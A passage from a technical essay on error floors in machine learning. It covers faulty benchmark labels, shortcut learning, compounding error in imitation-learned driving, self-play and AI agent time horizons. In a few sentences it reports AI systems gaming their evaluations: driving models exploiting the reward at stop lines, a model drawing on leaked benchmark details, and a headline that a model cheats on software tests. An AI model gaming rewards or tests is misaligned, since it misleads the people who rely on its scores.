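Later audits covered language model benchmarks, where an answer key or a set of automatic checks serves as the labels. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked parts of fifteen benchmarks that researchers had largely stopped using because they attributed the remaining errors to bad questions. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got "wrong". For most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or answer keys explained more than half of the apparent failures.

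The other failures were real, and some were consistent. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. This pattern had gone unnoticed because people took such failures for noise. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may no longer make this error.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with automatic tests to check each solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests, for example, required a function name that was not in the problem description. The faulty problems make up at least 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved only the fair problems would score at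 most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Wrong labels can hide a model's ability, but models had also seen some of the problems and solutions in training, which can inflate their scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included details from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some of its tests are so lax that incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

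FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians, shows that estimates of label error can be far too low. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* put the original error rate at 7% and reported that Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. By May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the total.

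| Test set | What the audit examined | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 images | 0.15% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 images | 5.8% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | A sample from 50 million drawings | About 10% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 problems | 5% in the text, but 26 removed (9%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | The 138 problems o3 often failed | 59%, or at least 16% of all 500 |
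| SWE-bench Pro | 731 tasks | 27% (AI-assisted review) to 34% (engineers) |
| FrontierMath | 350 problems | 42% |

### What 1% of wrong labels can hide

Suppose a test set of 10,000 traffic-light photographs has 100 wrong labels. A model that makes only one real mistake has a true accuracy of 99.99%, but it disagrees with about 100 labels, so it scores about 99%.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 photographs, 100 of them wrongly labelled. A model that makes 50 real mistakes (99.5% accuracy) can score anywhere from 98.5% to 99.5% on it. It scores lowest if all its mistakes are on correctly labelled photographs, because it then disagrees with those 50 labels and the 100 wrong ones. It scores highest if all its mistakes repeat wrong labels, because it then disagrees only with the other 50 wrong labels. A perfect model would score 99%, so a worse model can outscore a better one, and the scores alone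 are not enough to tell which is better. A larger test set with the same share of wrong labels has the same problem.

To verify 99.999% accuracy directly, a company would need a test set with well under one wrong label in 100,000. Rechecking only the photographs on which the model and the label disagree would mean checking at most 150 here instead of 10,000, but it would miss every mistake that the model shares with the labellers. Vendrow and colleagues used this shortcut, so they call their count of faulty questions a lower bound.

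### Random and systematic labelling errors

Wrong labels do less harm in training if they are random. Suppose labellers call an amber light red 10% of the time, for no reason visible in the photograph. Among thousands of similar photographs, 90% still have the right label, so answering amber minimises the average loss. The model can end up far more accurate than the labellers. Northcutt and colleagues cite several earlier researchers who considered label noise a minor problem, partly because they thought deep networks were naturally robust to it.

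But averaging needs many similar examples. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong and training amounts to a majority vote among similar photographs, the chance of learning the wrong answer is 10% with one photograph, 2.8% with three and about 0.03% with eleven. Random errors therefore persist in rare cases, which a model may have to memorise from a single example.

Systematic labeling errors, such as usually mistaking amber for red at sunset, do not average out. More sunset photographs only raise the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. The errors that Northcutt and colleagues found were mainly systematic. On photographs with wrong labels, larger networks predicted the wrong label more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected label less often.

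The effect was too small to change the overall ranking of models on the corrected ImageNet test. But if the prevalence of wrong labels increased by just 6%, the smaller network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50. A company that buys cheap labels and then a bigger network could therefore end up with a worse product even though its test score improved.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

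A model trained on perfectly labeled data can still fail when it is used in situations that differ from those in its training data. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. The model often fails because it has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being the reason for it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a model that decides whether to stop or go based on the surrounding cars instead of the traffic light.

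Suppose a driving model learns to follow the other cars instead of the traffic light, and their behaviour matches the light in 99.5% of recordings. The model then scores 99.5% on any test recorded in the same way. In the remaining cases, it follows a driver who runs a red light, or sets off with the next lane when only that lane has a green arrow. On an empty road at night, it has no cars to follow. In more recordings of the same streets, the shortcut works 199 times for every time it fails. Training on those failures pushes the model towards using the light, so this error can still fall slowly. If the shortcut never fails in the recordings, more of them won't help.

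In that case, a model that watches the cars and one that watches the light get identical scores, so the training data give no reason to prefer either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The same training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use.

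Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same photographs with the same settings, changing only the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

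The team found a similar pattern in ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. A hospital with that camera could therefore get a better or worse model by chance.

Engineers can partly fix underspecification by testing all the copies on unusual inputs and keeping the best. This doesn't work when a model scores better on the data by using the wrong pattern. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons made around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training pictures, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse.

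### Pneumonia detection across hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured the effect of a shortcut on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained one model on images from Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new images from both and on images from Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and the maximum is 1.

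| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together, ranked by hospital without looking at the image | 0.861 |

The last row of the table explains the first. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so knowing which hospital an image came from is enough to make a good guess about whether it shows pneumonia. The team trained another network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each. This knowledge doesn't help to tell apart images from the same hospital, and the pneumonia model scored much lower when tested within a single hospital.

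The team tested this explanation by varying how common pneumonia was in the training images from each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When it was ten times as common at one as at the other, the model scored higher on new images from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. In this case, changing the mix of images from the same two hospitals fixed the problem.

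The size of the drop is uncertain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the Indiana score runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Models trained at one of the two hospitals also did about as well in Indiana as on new images from their own hospital. Part of the drop could come from a difference in labelling, because curators read the Indiana reports by hand while software read most of the others.

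### Have broader models narrowed the gap?

Transfer from web images should leave fewer situations that are entirely new to a model. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that this works. It compared 58 vision models with 19 people in a laboratory, using photographs altered in six ways that hardly ever occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. The best models matched or beat the best people, whereas people used to do better on such tests.

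Li and colleagues invented new distortions because older tests use blur and noise, which are common in web images. A high score on those tests may only mean that the model was trained on similar images. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that larger models perform better under gradual changes such as increasing snow, though this is partly because they are more accurate to begin with.

*From Adults to Children* (Inácio, Proença and Neves, 2026) tested six broadly trained models and two conventional networks on children's chest X-rays after training them further on adult ones. Every model's AUC fell by more than ten percentage points, from around 92% on adults to around 78% on children, even though some of the six had already learned from large collections of chest X-rays. Retraining more of the network on the adult images helped on average, but a model's score on adults did not predict how well it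 would perform on children.

Labelling may explain part of the drop here too. Three radiologists labelled each adult training image, and a disease counted as present if any of them reported it, but only one radiologist labelled each child's image.

Other recent studies also found large drops in performance on data from new sources. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the size of the drop depended more on which two datasets the researchers paired than on the design of the network. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), a conventional model for detecting tuberculosis was nearly perfect on held-out images from its own source but much worse on two outside collections. The paper warns against concluding that supervised learning cannot generalise, since other training data or methods might change the result. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites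 a test in which eight models trained on satellite images lost about 15% to 20% in new places, with new sensors or at new times, about as much as models without that training.

The difference is likely because web collections cover the variety of everyday photographs much better than the variety of images from hospitals or satellites. Driving probably falls in between, because the web has many pictures of snow and traffic but few taken from the exact position of a car's sensors.

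A model that loses accuracy is less dangerous if it also becomes less confident, because the car can then slow down. According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), recent image models' confidence stays closer to their accuracy under distribution shift than older models' confidence does. But *Beyond Accuracy* found that models trained on satellite images were more overconfident on corrupted images than the models it compared them with. So we can't safely assume that a broadly trained model will become less confident when its accuracy falls.

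### Finding the cause of a floor

Engineers can often find the cause of an error floor by having several experts independently relabel a sample of the examples where the model's prediction differs from the label.

1. If the experts agree with one another but not with the label, the label is probably wrong.
2. If the experts disagree with one another, the engineers give them more information, such as a second camera view. If the experts then agree, the input lacked something that another sensor could supply. If they still disagree, several answers may be right, or nobody can know the answer yet.
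3. If the experts agree with the label, the model is at fault. The engineers add data of the same kind, and if the error keeps falling, it has not reached its floor.
4. The engineers repeat the test on examples from a new place, with the same people labelling under the same rules. If the model's error rises but the experts' does not, the cause is distribution shift. Training several copies then shows whether they all fail alike or only some do, which points to underspecification.

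The ImageNet audit by Northcutt and colleagues resembles the first two steps. Of the 2,916 labels that the workers rejected, only 49% were plain labelling mistakes with a clear replacement. For another 20%, most workers saw both the original label and the program's suggestion in the picture, and for 10% they saw neither. For the remaining 21%, no answer had a majority.

The first step fails if the experts make the same systematic mistake as the labellers. The engineers then need a record that does not depend on anyone's judgement of the image. For a traffic light, this could be the log from its control computer.

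### Which floors can be lowered

The fourth premise is true, but it is a weak argument against supervised learning in general, because it applies only to adding more data of the same kind. A company can correct wrong labels by relabelling the data or by taking labels from a better source, such as the traffic-light log, although this can be expensive, as the FrontierMath audit shows. A second sensor can settle many ambiguous images, unless fog or glare impairs both sensors. No sensor can detect a decision that a pedestrian has not yet made, so the car has to drive slowly enough to be safe whatever the pedestrian decides.

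Distribution shift is the hardest cause to remove. Engineers can remove the shortcuts they know about by collecting more varied data, such as recordings in which the other cars don't follow the light. But they may not suspect a shortcut until it fails, and no collection includes every city, camera and kind of patient. The world also changes, so a model that meets its target this year can miss it next year, and the company has to keep collecting data and testing for as long as the cars are on the road.

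## When a model's actions change what it sees next

A driving model's own steering can cause distribution shift, just as new cities and new cameras can. Mislabelling a photograph of a traffic light doesn't change the next photograph, but if a model steers a little too far left, the next camera image shows the road from 30 centimetres off the centre of the lane. The human drivers in the training recordings hardly ever drove there, so the model has few examples of how to get back. Its next decision is more likely to be wrong, which can take the car somewhere with even fewer examples. More recordings of good drivers help little, because good drivers rarely need to recover.

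### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how bad this can get. Let ε be the model's error rate per decision in the situations the expert gets into, where an error is any action that differs from the expert's, and let T be the number of decisions in a drive.

1. If errors had no effect on later inputs, the model would make εT errors per drive on average.
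2. After its first error, the car may be somewhere the expert never went. The error rate ε says nothing about such places, so in the worst case every remaining decision is wrong. One error can then lead to as many as T.
3. The probability that a drive contains a first error is at most εT. The expected number of errors is therefore at most εT × T, or εT².

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100 (ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second), a drive has 0.1 errors on average without compounding and up to ten with it. The average reaches ten if the model gets the first decision wrong in 10% of drives, makes no other mistakes on the expert's path, and never recovers. If the first error is equally likely at every step, the average is about five. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) points out that in some problems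 the cost does grow with the square of T.

Compounding errors could make the accuracy requirement much stricter. If errors don't compound, a model that makes ten decisions a second needs an error rate of at most one in 36,000 to average no more than one error an hour. If they do, the bound guarantees the same result only when the error rate is at most one in 1.3 billion.

But a real car may make far fewer errors than the bound allows. If a car usually gets back to its lane within five decisions, the 0.1 first errors in the example lead to about 0.5 errors in total, not ten. The bound is also useless for long drives, because at T = 1,000 it allows 1,000 errors, which is the most any model could make. Most differences from the expert's action are also harmless.

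### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects labels for the situations that the model itself gets into.

1. Train a model on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the model drive, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, train a new model, and return to step 2.

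Suppose a single wrong action adds at most u to the total penalty if the expert takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, one of the models has an expected extra penalty of about uTε instead of T²ε. If the expert can always recover quickly, u is small and the extra penalty grows only in proportion to T, the length of the drive. But ε is now the error rate on all the collected situations, including the strange ones, so it may be higher than before.

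The method beat earlier ones in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., where crashes are harmless. On a public road, step 2 means letting a model that drives badly control a real car. Ross and colleagues note that the first few models may make many mistakes, so they allow the expert to take control part of the time, less in each round. That makes the early rounds safer, but the model then reaches fewer of the situations the method is supposed to collect. A safety driver who takes over in time also prevents the car from recording the worst of those situations. Step 3 is awkward too, because people aren't used to saying how far they would turn the wheel when they aren't driving.

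A simulator removes the danger, and a program can replace the human expert. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) does both with a system called Gigapixel. Its expert, a driving program that receives the exact positions of everything in the simulation, labels situations for a model that receives only images.

### When long drives do no extra harm

Ross and Bagnell take the model's error rate as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra study how many recorded drives a model needs, and find that plain imitation can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests.

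Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and one of the candidate models copies the expert perfectly. A candidate that would differ from the expert somewhere in 1% of drives will probably disagree with at least one of the first few hundred recordings, and training then rejects it. One disagreement anywhere in a drive is enough, so longer drives don't make bad candidates harder to reject. After n recorded drives, the chance that the chosen model departs from the expert at all during a new drive is about

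log(number of candidates) ÷ n

With 22,000 candidates and 10,000 recordings, this is one drive in 1,000. Even if the model gets all 100 decisions wrong in such a drive, it averages only 0.1 errors per drive. The older analysis would give ten errors per drive, because it would treat 0.001 as the error rate per decision and multiply it by T². But a model that goes wrong in one drive in 1,000 has that error rate only if it gets every decision in that drive wrong, in which case its errors can't compound any further.

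So the expected penalty grows in proportion to the length of the drive, or not at all if the total penalty for a drive has a fixed maximum. Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and longer episodes did not make the imitator worse. They also proved that methods like DAgger cannot improve on plain imitation under these conditions, although they think such methods probably help in practice.

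The conditions are demanding. The same model has to act at every step, because using a separate model for each step brings back the quadratic growth in error. That growth can also return if the expert acts differently on different occasions, as human drivers do, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. One of the candidate models also has to match the expert, which none can do if, for example, a driver slows down because of a siren and the car has no microphone.

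### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the model matches the expert's actions exactly most of the time. A model can do this when choosing chess moves or words, but one that steers 2.01 degrees when the expert steered 2.00 has not matched the expert. With continuous actions like steering, nearly every decision is slightly off, and the model's performance depends on whether these small differences grow or fade.

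Suppose each decision adds an offset of one millimetre. If earlier offsets shrink by 10% at every step, the total never exceeds one centimetre. If they grow by 10% instead, the first offset alone grows to about 14 metres after 100 steps.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that imitation can make a system unstable even when disturbances fade quickly both with no steering and with the expert in control. In some such tasks, a model's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The proof uses two systems that the recordings do not contain enough information to tell apart. Each has an expert whose steering keeps that system stable but would destabilise the other. A model that copies the expert closely will therefore make one of the two systems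 unstable, even though both would be stable with no steering.

The result covers every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, if the resulting model is smooth and any randomness in its actions does not depend on the situation. Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways around it. One is action chunking, in which the model chooses several actions at once and carries them all out before choosing again. Another is a diffusion policy, which samples actions from a distribution that can have a complicated shape. In their simulation of a hard case, plain imitation drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and adding chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Plain imitation also works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. But if disturbances grow by themselves, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential compounding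 of errors in the worst case.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines both remedies, chunking and wider data. Chunking has a drawback for a car, because a child may step into the road while the car is still carrying out a chunk of actions it chose earlier.

| Result | Main assumptions | Growth of cost with number of steps T |
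|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Fixed error rate on the expert's situations; no recovery | Up to T² |
| Ross and colleagues (DAgger) | Expert labels the model's own situations and can recover from its mistakes | T |
| Foster and colleagues | Consistent expert whom one candidate matches exactly; same model at every step | T, or none if the total cost has a fixed maximum |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions; smooth model; unknown system; expert recordings only | Exponential in the worst case |

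These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. The last row is closer to driving, since steering and braking are continuous, but it describes specially constructed hard cases. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, and it did no worse on longer walks. Theory therefore doesn't settle how much errors compound in a real car, which only closed-loop tests can measure.

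### Perturbed training examples

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale ran such tests at Waymo (*ChauffeurNet*, 2018). They trained a model on about 60 days of continuous human driving, cut into some 30 million examples. The model took in a map-like view from above, showing the road, traffic lights and other road users, and produced a path for the car to follow. When trained by plain imitation, it handled stop signs, red lights and lane following but failed in harder situations.

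One cause was a shortcut like those described in the previous section. The input included the car's recent movements, and a human driver approaching a stop sign is already slowing down. A model can therefore learn to stop only when the car is already slowing, so in closed loop it never starts to slow down. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues removed the past movements from half of the training examples.

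ChauffeurNet altered recorded drives to teach its model to recover from mistakes. It moved the car's position at the middle of a path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original destination. This gave the model examples of recovery without anyone having to drive badly. ChauffeurNet also added penalties for overlapping other road users or leaving the road, and switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples.

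They then placed the simulated car off-centre and at an angle on the approach to a curve, in 20 variations. The model trained by plain imitation recovered in none of them. Adding only the altered drives to the training let it recover in half, and the model trained with the full method recovered in all 20. In another 20 tests, a parked car was in the way. Most versions of the model hit it about half the time, and the one trained with the full method hit it in 10% of tests. In some of these tests, the simulated car started too fast for any driver to get past safely.

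The full method also drove a real car, although Bansal and colleagues considered it not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software. It drove far better than plain imitation, despite having a larger open-loop error. The tests are small, but the difference between zero out of 20 and 20 out of 20 is strong evidence that errors compound and that better data can correct much of the problem. The altered drives are still labelled examples, so this part of the remedy is supervised learning. Altering the drives works like the spread-out recordings in Simchowitz and colleagues' theory, but it requires an input that engineers can easily redraw, and raw camera images are much harder to redraw.

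### Imitation with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for their results. Training makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The model learns from its own mistakes without an expert having to label them.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) combined reinforcement learning with imitation at Waymo. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The reward penalised the car only for getting too close to other vehicles or to the edge of the road, and the model was supposed to learn everything else by imitation. A separate classifier estimated how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss, so the team could focus on the hardest ones. The car failed a test if it hit something or left the road.

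The table gives results for models trained on the hardest 10% of segments. In closed-loop imitation, the model drives in the simulator and learns to end up in the same kinds of situations as the expert.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
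| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation with reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

Lu and colleagues highlight a 38% reduction in failures, which compares the combined method with closed-loop imitation on the hardest segments. The reduction is 55% compared with plain imitation. But closed-loop imitation did slightly better on the full test set, and the combined method drove less distance, which by itself gives a car fewer chances to hit something.

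None of these models is nearly accurate enough for driving. A failure in 2.8% of ten-second segments is about one every six minutes. Some of these failures occurred because the other road users in the simulator repeated their recorded movements and could not react to the car. In a sample of 40 failures of the combined method, 15 were collisions in which another road user ran into the car because it was no longer where the human driver had been.

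### Self-play without human data

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving model without recordings of human driving. In self-play, copies of one model control all the cars in a simulator and learn by reinforcement as they drive among one another, so the other cars drive better as the model improves. The simulator, Gigaflow, produces 42 years of driving per hour on a single computer with eight graphics processors, and training covered 1.6 billion kilometres.

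The resulting model beat the best earlier results on three driving benchmarks, including tests among recorded human drivers. In simulation, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, or about 150,000 hours. This is far more reliable than a failure every six minutes, although the two tests used different simulators and traffic. It suggests that compounding error comes from learning from recordings, and need not limit a model that practises on its own mistakes.

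One of the strongest results of 2026 used reinforcement learning first and imitation afterwards, whereas Lu and colleagues used both throughout training. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a teacher model that learned entirely by trial and error, starting from random behaviour. It trained for about 21 hours on 96 processors, in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once, all built from recorded traffic scenes. The teacher was given the exact position of every road user, which a real car does not have. A second model, the student, then learned to produce the teacher's paths from camera images.

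On nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark that scores 15-second drives from 0 to 100, the teacher averaged 93.0, while replaying the human driver's recorded path averaged 83.1. Most of this gap comes from tests in which the other cars react, because a recorded path cannot adjust to them. When the other cars also repeated their recorded movements, the teacher scored 93.2 and the replay scored 91.2.

The student scored 95.3 on another benchmark, NAVSIM, which is only partly closed-loop, against 94.8 for the human driver. Its total was higher because it made faster progress. It scored lower on avoiding collisions, at 99.2 against the human's 100, so the higher total does not mean it drives more safely. All of these figures come from the developer.

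The student is trained by supervised learning to reproduce labels attached to recorded images. But the labels come from a program trained by reinforcement learning, which can supply several for each scene, one for each place the car might go. Reinforcement learning can therefore supply better labels for supervised learning instead of replacing it.

### The simulator and the reward

A common objection is that these methods only replace one source of difficulty with another, because the model now depends on how realistic the simulator is and whether the reward describes good driving, rather than on what human drivers happened to do.

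Good evidence supports the objection. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes models trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the team hopes to deploy them. The models usually turned from the correct lane and got through intersections without collisions. But they also ignored stop signs and exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines. They relied too much on other cars to cooperate, since a model trained only with copies of itself has little experience of drivers who won't give way.

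*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained driving models by self-play for 100 billion steps and tested them among their own copies and among cars that follow a simple rule-based formula. Longer training did not close the performance gap between the two tests. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises Gigaflow for using only artificial maps and for giving all its cars the same dynamics.

One response is to vary the reward during training so that some copies of the model drive more aggressively or cautiously than others. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did this, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* considers it highly effective. *SPACeR* (2025) keeps the model close to human habits by adding a reward for actions to which a separate model of human drivers assigns high probability. Making the simulated traffic react also helps. In *PerlAD* (2026), closed-loop driving improved as the share of reactive training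 scenes rose.

A small amount of human driving data can also help. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports how often models caused a collision among rule-based cars. With 100 maps to practise on, the rate was 28.9% without human data and 16.8% with 30 minutes of it, but rose to 21.8% with three hours. Adding maps helped much more. Without human data, the rate fell to 5.8% with 1,000 maps and 3.2% with 10,000.

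These replies show that engineers can reduce the problem, but the variety of the simulated world now matters just as the variety of the recordings did. As with generated scenes, a model can practise only with hazards that the simulator contains. A mistake in the reward is like a systematic labelling error, and more practice makes the model better at exploiting it. Training in simulation can still be worthwhile, because a reward with a few terms is easier to inspect and correct than millions of recorded decisions, and a simulated car can crash repeatedly without harm.

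## From the error of a part to the error of a system

A driving model is one part of a larger system, and people care about the system's error rate. That rate can be far higher than the model's if a task needs many correct steps in a row, or far lower if other parts catch the model's mistakes.

### Chains of steps

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failed step ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 100 steps at 99% each, the task succeeds only 37% of the time.

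| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically never |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | Practically never |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |

As a rule of thumb, the tolerable error rate per step is the tolerable failure rate for the task divided by the number of steps. To complete 1,000 steps without an error 99% of the time, a system can fail on only about one step in 100,000, an accuracy of 99.999% (five nines) per step.

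The formula assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. If the system detects and corrects nine errors in ten, the effective accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and a 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. Clustered errors also cause fewer tasks to fail. If every step fails in one run out of 100 and no step fails in the others, the success rate is 99% both for each step and for the whole task.

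### A detector that runs ten times a second

A pedestrian detector that checks ten images a second and is right 99.99% of the time would make 3.6 errors an hour, nearly all of them harmless. At 30 miles per hour the car moves about 1.3 metres between images, so missing a pedestrian in one image hardly delays the braking. Tracking software also covers short gaps by keeping a pedestrian on record until the detector has missed him in, say, three images in a row. If misses were independent, three in a row would have a probability of one in a trillion, and the car would lose a pedestrian about once in 28 million hours.

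But misses come in runs, as the traffic-light model's errors do, because low sun or an unusual coat affects consecutive images alike. If only one error in 1,000 begins a run of several seconds, the car loses track of a pedestrian about every 280 hours, which is 100,000 times as often as it would if errors were independent.

Tracking can also fail by itself. Investigators of the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Arizona found that the car's software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each switch, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

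### How long can an AI agent work without failing?

The best data on long chains come from AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with many steps on their own, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, so the data tell us more about how errors accumulate over many steps than about supervised learning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives agents software tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time skilled people need, at which METR predicts that the agent succeeds half the time.

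Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of these results, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then halves at regular intervals, like the radioactivity of a decaying substance. An agent that completes a one-day task half the time completes a two-day task a quarter of the time. The horizon for any success rate q follows from the 50% horizon:

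horizon at q = horizon at 50% × ln(q) ÷ ln(0.5)

This makes the horizon at 80% reliability 0.32 of the 50% horizon, falling to about 1/70 of it at 99% and 1/700 at 99.9%. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. When Ord wrote, horizons were doubling every seven months, so adding a nine at the same task length would take about two years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would shorten the wait to 13 months.

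In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Under Ord's formula, which assumes a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon should be at least 5 hours and 9 minutes, so the model does worse on shorter tasks than the formula predicts.

That is weaker evidence against the formula than it looks, because METR reads both horizons off a single fitted curve rather than measuring them separately. The long end of the curve is also poorly known. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus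 4.6, as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

Extrapolating to high reliability is even worse. The table assumes a 50% horizon of 16 hours and shows what three kinds of curve imply. The second and third, the Weibull and log-logistic curves, pass through both of METR's figures for Mythos Preview. The Weibull curve is a standard generalisation of Ord's formula that lets the failure rate rise or fall, and the log-logistic curve is the kind METR uses.

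| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5 h 9 min | 14 minutes | 83 seconds |
| Log-logistic | 3 h 6 min | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Weibull | 3 h 6 min | 2 minutes | 4 seconds |

An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two days may thus reach 99.9% reliability only on tasks that take a person seconds. Nobody has measured this. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Hamilton (2026) estimates that telling the Weibull and log-logistic curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

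In November 2026, METR released new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America, the new set adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Longer tasks help estimate the 50% horizon, but the 99% horizon depends on short tasks.

### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that the failure rate appeared to fall with task length for every model. It fell faster for people, which could mean that people are better at correcting their mistakes. Ord therefore wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that his constant failure rate was probably wrong.

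Ord had mentioned another explanation in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a 50% chance of failure each hour, and half are easy, with a 1% chance. The average failure rate in the first hour is about 25%. After five hours, nearly all the hard tasks have failed, and the average for those still running is under 3%. The rate appears to have fallen almost tenfold, although it stayed constant for each task.

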